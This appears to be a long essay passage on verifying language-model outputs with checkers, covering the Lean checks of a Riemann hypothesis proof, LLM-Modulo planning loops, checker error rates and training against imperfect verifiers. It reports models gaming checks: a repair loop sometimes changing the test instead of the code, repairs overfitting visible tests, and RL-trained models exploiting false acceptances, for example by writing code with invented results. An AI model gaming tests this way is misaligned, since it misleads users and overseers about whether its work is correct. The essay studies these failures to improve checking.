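The checkers worked on the export, which cannot run code or interfere with the program that reads it. Head Topics reports the results from Sutherland's log. Nanoda accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of calculation steps. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* reports that nanoda validated 1,484,729 declarations in a separate check by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo.

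Lean's official kernel had accepted each module separately, but two further checks with it were still running when ENTER.CO described the log on 22 November. The day before, the Lean and Mathlib communities had issued a joint statement certifying that the theorem statement and the proof were both correct. Mint (2026) quotes the joint statement and reports that the communities had also used con-ron, and that both con-ron and con-leche have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

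Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that the result could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. On its own, that argument would be weaker than it sounds, because a false proof had passed two kernels only four months earlier. The soundness proofs strengthen it, because a false proof could get past con-leche or con-ron only through a fault that their soundness theorems do not cover, and would also need other faults in nanoda and the official kernel. Sutherland put the chance that something was amiss at "approximately zero" in a Scientific American interview cited by Xataka.

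The checks did not depend on how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the proof, or on its form. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Root.cz reports that the shorter version keeps the same five main theorems and also passed independent checks.

### What expense records and legal advice lack

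A company could write its travel policy in Lean, have a model prove that each expense claim obeys it, and run each proof through every available kernel. This would remove almost all doubt about the reasoning, but every kernel would still accept a proof based on a misread bill.

The Riemann hypothesis is unusual in several ways that matter for the check:

| | Riemann hypothesis | Expense claim | Legal advice |
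|---|---|---|---|
| Who settled the statement? | Experts, before the proof existed | A manager, for one company | Legislatures and courts, sometimes after the events |
| What facts come from outside the file? | None | The bill, the payment and the reason for the trip | What happened, and what the client can prove |
| Are all the terms defined? | Yes, down to the axioms | "Reasonable" costs are not | Many terms depend on judgement |
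| Who can repeat the check? | Anyone with a powerful enough computer | Staff with access to the records | Lawyers, who may disagree |

The reliance on outside facts is the hardest difference to remove. The truth of the hypothesis follows from definitions that are all in the file, so a checker needs no information about the world. A question of employment law may depend on what two people said in a meeting. A kernel can check what follows from an account of that meeting, but not whether the account is accurate.

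Undefined terms cause a different problem. If a programmer replaces "reasonable notice" with exact conditions, a court could later reject those conditions. Mathlib's definition of the zeta function doesn't have this risk, because no authority can change its meaning after the proof is finished.

People with time to examine a checker are also scarce. Dozens of people spent a weekend rebuilding the Riemann proof, and specialists had studied its statement for years, but a company may have only one programmer who understands its expense checker. Nobody is likely to write a soundness proof for that checker, and a second implementation may be worth building only for rules that apply to many thousands of claims.

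Several parts of the method do not depend on mathematics. The company can keep the checker small, run any code from a model in a sandbox, and have the checker use the approved definitions even if the output supplies its own. It can also copy the axiom list by having the checker print, for each approved claim, the facts it took on trust, such as "the model read the total as €36" and "the employee reported a client visit". An auditor could then compare the total with the bill and ask the client about the visit.

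## Running the loop and measuring its errors

When a checker refuses an output, a program can send the reason back to the model and ask for another attempt:

```
feedback = none
repeat up to N times:
    output = generate(request, feedback)
    verdict, reason = check(output, specification, outside facts)
    store the output, verdict and reason
    if the verdict is "accept": release the output and stop
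    if a person must decide: refer the case and stop
    feedback = reason
refer the case to a person, with all N attempts
```

The loop should retry only when a more accurate output could fix the problem. If an expense claim lacks its currency, the model can read the bill again and complete the record. But a rejected claim for a €62 dinner may be accurate, and a retry, like a mask, could push the model to write a smaller amount. The programmer can mark each rule in advance, so that the loop either retries or refers a possible real breach to a person.

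### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, described such a loop for planning, called LLM-Modulo. A language model generates a plan, and a set of *critics* tests it. Hard critics, such as the plan validator VAL, test correctness. Soft critics assess style or preferences and may themselves be language models. A controller combines their objections into the next prompt, and the loop releases a plan only when it passes every hard critic.

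If the critics accept only valid plans, the system is sound, because every plan that leaves the loop is valid however poor the generator is. The generator limits the system's completeness, which here means that the loop finds a plan whenever one exists. A complete checker, as defined earlier, only has to accept the conforming outputs it receives. With sound critics, a generator that produced random strings would hardly ever get a plan through the loop, but any plan that did get through would be valid.

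The loop also can't show that a problem has no solution. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 block-stacking problems with impossible goals. The model recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A sound critic would reject all 54 plans, but rejecting plans, however many, doesn't rule out a valid one that the model never proposed. The loop's last message should therefore be "no plan found in ten attempts" rather than "no plan exists".

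In this design, experts help write the action model once for each subject, and users complete the specification once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the retries because repeated prompting takes too much time, and because someone who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be supplying the answer. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

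### Planning results from 2024

In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models could not plan by themselves. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. With VAL's error reports as feedback for up to 15 rounds, the success rate rose to 82% on block-stacking problems and 70% on delivery problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, the success rate with feedback was only about 10%. Disguising the names does not affect VAL's checks, so the limit was the model's ability to propose a valid plan.

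Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the loop on four scheduling tasks, with at most ten rounds:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
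| Meetings with friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar appointments | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

On the calendar task, a smaller model did worse when the feedback reported only that the time did not work than when it listed every conflict. Reporting just the first conflict worked about as well as the full list.

Gundawar and colleagues write that every released answer is guaranteed correct, but the guarantee is only that the answer passes the critics. They took the critics from the benchmarks' own grading code, so the experiment could not reveal wrong answers that this code accepts. In the meeting task, for example, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic they describe tests only whether each planned meeting is feasible. A plan to meet one friend could therefore pass. They did find and correct the opposite error in the calendar benchmark, where the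 grader rejected valid times because it allowed only one right answer per problem.

Better generators gained more from the same loop. On 110 hard block-stacking problems, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved about 24% alone and 98.2% in the loop, which raised the cost from $52 to $139. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the loop raised its score from 12.7% to 43.6%. On planning trips through ten cities, it reached only 15.5%, and the researchers stopped after four rounds because the bill had reached $535. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in their standard planning sets in about a tenth of a second each. Where such a solver exists, it is often the better choice. The loop is more useful for tasks that a program can check but that are hard to give to a solver.

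### Planning with newer models

Newer language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, some far larger than those in the earlier tests, and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best classical planner 234, GPT-5 205 and GPT-3.5 none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. The models use far more computation than the classical planners, which often need only seconds on one processor.

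The benefit of a formal system around the model now varies greatly between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with the same models in a pipeline built on the planning language PDDL. GPT-5.4 did much better in the pipeline, with perfect scores on three of four datasets and over 90% on the fourth. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline. A checker can still be worth running when it doesn't raise a model's success rate, because it identifies the plans that fail. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, VAL separated the 245 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved from the 115 that it had not.

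*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LLM-Modulo that Kambhampati also worked on, runs the checks while the model is reasoning. At intervals, the system copies the run so far and prompts the copy to extract the facts a check needs, such as the moves made in a maze. Ordinary code then tests these facts while the original run continues. If the code finds a violation, the system discards everything the model wrote after the copy was made and resumes with an explanation of the error. The system waits for the result only before actions that change something, such as a database entry. On a customer-service benchmark for a telephone company, *interwhen* raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 32% to 87%.

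After more than five failed corrections, the system outputs "No solution", which a user could easily misread as meaning that the problem has no solution. Bhat and colleagues also exclude errors in the extracted facts from their guarantee. If those facts include a move that the model did not make, the code tests the wrong maze path.

### The chance that an accepted output is correct

Let *p* be the chance that the generator's output meets the requirement, *a* the false-rejection rate and *b* the false-acceptance rate. An output can be right and pass, with probability *p*(1 − *a*), or it can be wrong and pass, with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. The chance that an accepted output is correct is therefore

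*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*].

Suppose that a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs and wrongly accepts 10% of faulty ones. For 1,000 outputs, the result depends heavily on the generator:

| | Generator right 70% of the time | Generator right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 700 | 200 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 686 | 196 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 80 |
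| Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 96% | 71% |

A supplier who reports only the checker's error rates therefore hasn't told customers how far they can trust an accepted output. For the weaker generator, false acceptances matter more than false rejections. Halving the false acceptance rate to 5% would raise the share of accepted outputs that are correct from 71% to 83%, while increasing the false rejection rate tenfold, to 20%, would lower it only to 67%.

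The rate *b* covers every wrong output that passes, whether the cause is a misread bill or a bug in the checker.

Checkers' measured error rates vary widely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that a rule-based checker of mathematical answers rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. On the same problems, a language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. If the generator were right 20% of the time, only about 38% of the answers accepted by the language-model checker would be correct.

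Gupta and Joshi find that whether a checker tends to reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it. For example, software tests that cover too few cases tend to accept wrong programs.

### What retries change

If the model cannot solve a task, every output is wrong, so retrying only adds chances for the checker to accept a wrong output. If each of *n* attempts independently has probability *b* of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *b*)^*n*. For *b* = 10% and ten attempts, this is about 65%.

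The effect on a whole batch of tasks depends on what a 70% success rate means. If the model has a 70% chance on every attempt at every task, the share of accepted outputs that are correct stays at 96%, however many retries the loop allows. But suppose instead that the model always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the other 30%. With the same checker, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct accepted output | Tasks with a wrong accepted output | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
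|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 3.0% | 96% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 8.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 70.0% | 19.5% | 78% |

The retries first recover the few correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejected. After that, almost all of them go to tasks the model cannot solve. A second attempt adds 1.4 percentage points of correct outputs and 2.7 points of wrong ones, so if a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, the company should stop after one attempt.

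Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this pattern with real programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled solutions until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited retries. When wrong programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model with a high penalty. The models are old, but the argument applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong outputs and any generator for which some tasks are much harder than others.

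#### When attempts are not independent

The 65% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of passing. If the model repeats the same wrong output ten times, a checker with fixed rules returns the same verdict each time, and the chance of at least one false acceptance stays at 10%. Zhang (2026) similarly notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that weak software tests accept the same wrong program every time it appears. An average false-acceptance rate of 10% may therefore combine a few wrong outputs that always pass with many that never do.

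Feedback also breaks the assumption, because each attempt depends on the verdict before it. A message that the robot is not holding the key can lead to a real repair, which raises *p*. But feedback reveals what the checker tests, and a change that satisfies only those tests raises *b*.

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues studied this in repairs to Python software in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025). For each of 449 reported bugs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a repair and a test. In 229 cases the first repair passed the test, but 50 of those repairs (22%) failed hidden tests from the project. The researchers sent the other 220 through a feedback loop of up to 15 rounds. Only 22 of them then passed the test, and 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests.

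In one case, a web page had to display stored data in a standard format. The revised code handled the single value in the visible test but failed on other values in the hidden test. The rise from 22% to 64% does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the bugs that reached the loop were harder and the loop sometimes changed the test instead of the code. When the model received only a pass-or-fail result, 8 of 14 accepted repairs were still wrong.

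A company can limit this by keeping some tests out of the feedback and running them once, on the output it is about to release. If a failure leads to more retries, those tests become part of the feedback too.

### Training against an imperfect checker

Developers also use checkers to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to each question, a checker scores each answer 1 or 0, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training can make that kind more common.

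In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on arithmetic, where they knew every right answer and could add errors to a perfect checker. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. Consistent false rejections had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered them. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

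Consistent false acceptances did more damage. In some runs the model's true accuracy stopped improving early, and in others it fell almost to zero while the checker kept giving high scores. The outcome depended on which behaviour the error rewarded. When one faulty checker accepted any answer containing a certain polite opening word, the model added the word but still did mostly correct arithmetic. Another checker rewarded a word associated with programming, and the model began to write code with invented results.

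The checker's initial error rate did not predict how much the model's accuracy would suffer. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low made accuracy level off. When the researchers limited the error to one side, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final accuracy was worse. They suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. Using a perfect checker at every tenth training step largely repaired the milder cases, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

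Not every flaw in a real checker has such effects. Zhang trained small models on 250 simple programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or more than a hundred stricter ones. The weaker original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.20 points. The models already made the same mistakes before training, and training did not increase how often they made them. Zhang limits this conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

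Gupta and Joshi reconcile such results by asking whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Their explanation fits the studies they reviewed, but 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

Repeated prompting can find a checker's weaknesses without training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker searched for incorrect software repairs that would pass a benchmark's tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. A company runs a similar search when it rewrites its prompt until more outputs pass.

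The verdicts do not reveal accepted errors, because these count as passes just as correct answers do. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that the information available during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is not, in general, enough to detect accepted errors. By separately auditing some answers, they could reduce accepted errors while increasing correct answers.

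### Estimating the error rates

An audit can use three kinds of test item:

| Test items | What they estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of correct outputs with one deliberate fault each | False acceptances, for each kind of fault | The model's own mistakes may be of other kinds |
| Correct outputs in varied forms | False rejections | The examples may be tidier than real work |
| Random real outputs that people judge | Both rates, on actual work | Judging is slow, and people also make mistakes |

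#### Seeded faults

If the company plants 300 faults in expense records and the checker catches all of them, the false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 1%, the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were *b*, the chance of no misses would be (1 − *b*)^300, which is about 5% when *b* is 1% and even less for larger *b*. For *n* faults without a miss, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

The bound applies only to the kind of fault the company planted, and only if the 300 faults resemble a random sample of that kind. If they are 50 faults from each of six kinds, the bound for any single kind is about 6%. The validator's perfect score in the argument-graph experiment likewise applies only to the planted kinds of defect.

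A test can miss an entire kind of fault, as an example in Gupta and Joshi's survey shows. One checker of mathematical answers accepted any result that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more. An audit that planted 300 off-by-one errors in answers below 10,000 would have found no misses and reported a miss rate of at most 1%. The planted faults should therefore include very large and very small values, amounts on either side of each limit, and mistakes that people have found in the generator's real outputs.

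#### Correct controls

The controls should include different ways of writing the same correct answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites certified as equivalent. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on forms that it was supposed to handle. For expense claims, good controls would include a bill of exactly €40, a hotel stay that runs past the end of a month, and a name with an accent.

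#### Outputs judged by people

The third kind of test uses real outputs, and the judges should not know the checker's verdicts. Suppose the checker accepted 716 of 1,000 claims and rejected 284. The company draws 200 at random from each group. The judges find 8 wrong claims among the accepted ones (4%) and 10 correct claims among the rejected ones (5%). Scaled up to all 1,000 claims, the results are:

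- About 29 wrong claims passed and 270 did not, so *b* is 29/299, or about 10%.
- About 14 correct claims failed and 687 passed, so *a* is 14/701, or about 2%.

Judging only the accepted claims would give the share of them that are wrong, but not *b*, which also depends on how many wrong claims the checker caught. The estimate of *b* is rough, because with 8 errors in 200, the true share of wrong claims among those accepted could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, which puts *b* between about 4% and 17%.

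A stricter checker can replace some of this human work, but not all. Zhang used written rules to examine 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones, with people deciding disputed cases. About 48% were confirmed as real errors, so counting every disagreement as a false acceptance would have roughly doubled the number of false acceptances. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates false rejections while a system is running through an appeals process, which gives some rejected answers a second check. Gupta and Joshi put the share rechecked at about 10% of rejections.

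Both rates can change when the generator does. In one study in the survey, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A company that upgrades its model should therefore measure the checker's error rates again and report them separately for easy and hard cases.

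### What to report with a verdict

"Verified" on its own does not tell a reader which requirements a program tested. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a checker's version, settings and error rates on the generator's own outputs. A company needs the same information and more, because its staff may act on a single verdict. For one hotel claim, the report might contain:

| Item | Example |
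|---|---|
| Verdict | Conforms to the travel rules, version 14 |
| Author of the specification | A programmer wrote it from the policy, and the travel manager approved it on 3 March |
| Checker | Version 2.6, with the standard settings |
| Assumptions | The card statement is complete, and the model read the city correctly |
| Coverage | The checker tested 9 of the policy's 12 requirements, but not the purpose of the trip |
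| Unresolved requirements | Whether the taxi fare was "reasonable", which is now with the manager |
| Attempts | Accepted on the second of at most three, after a missing date |
| Measured errors | No misses among 300 altered amounts (upper bound 1%); 8 of 200 accepted claims wrong in the May review |

The report should include the number of attempts, because an output that passed on the tenth try is more likely to be wrong than one that passed on the first, at least when some tasks are beyond the model. The coverage entry should name the untested requirements, since "9 of 12" doesn't show whether the most important one was tested. A person reviewing this claim would then know to ask about the taxi and the reason for the trip, and would not need to recalculate the hotel bill.
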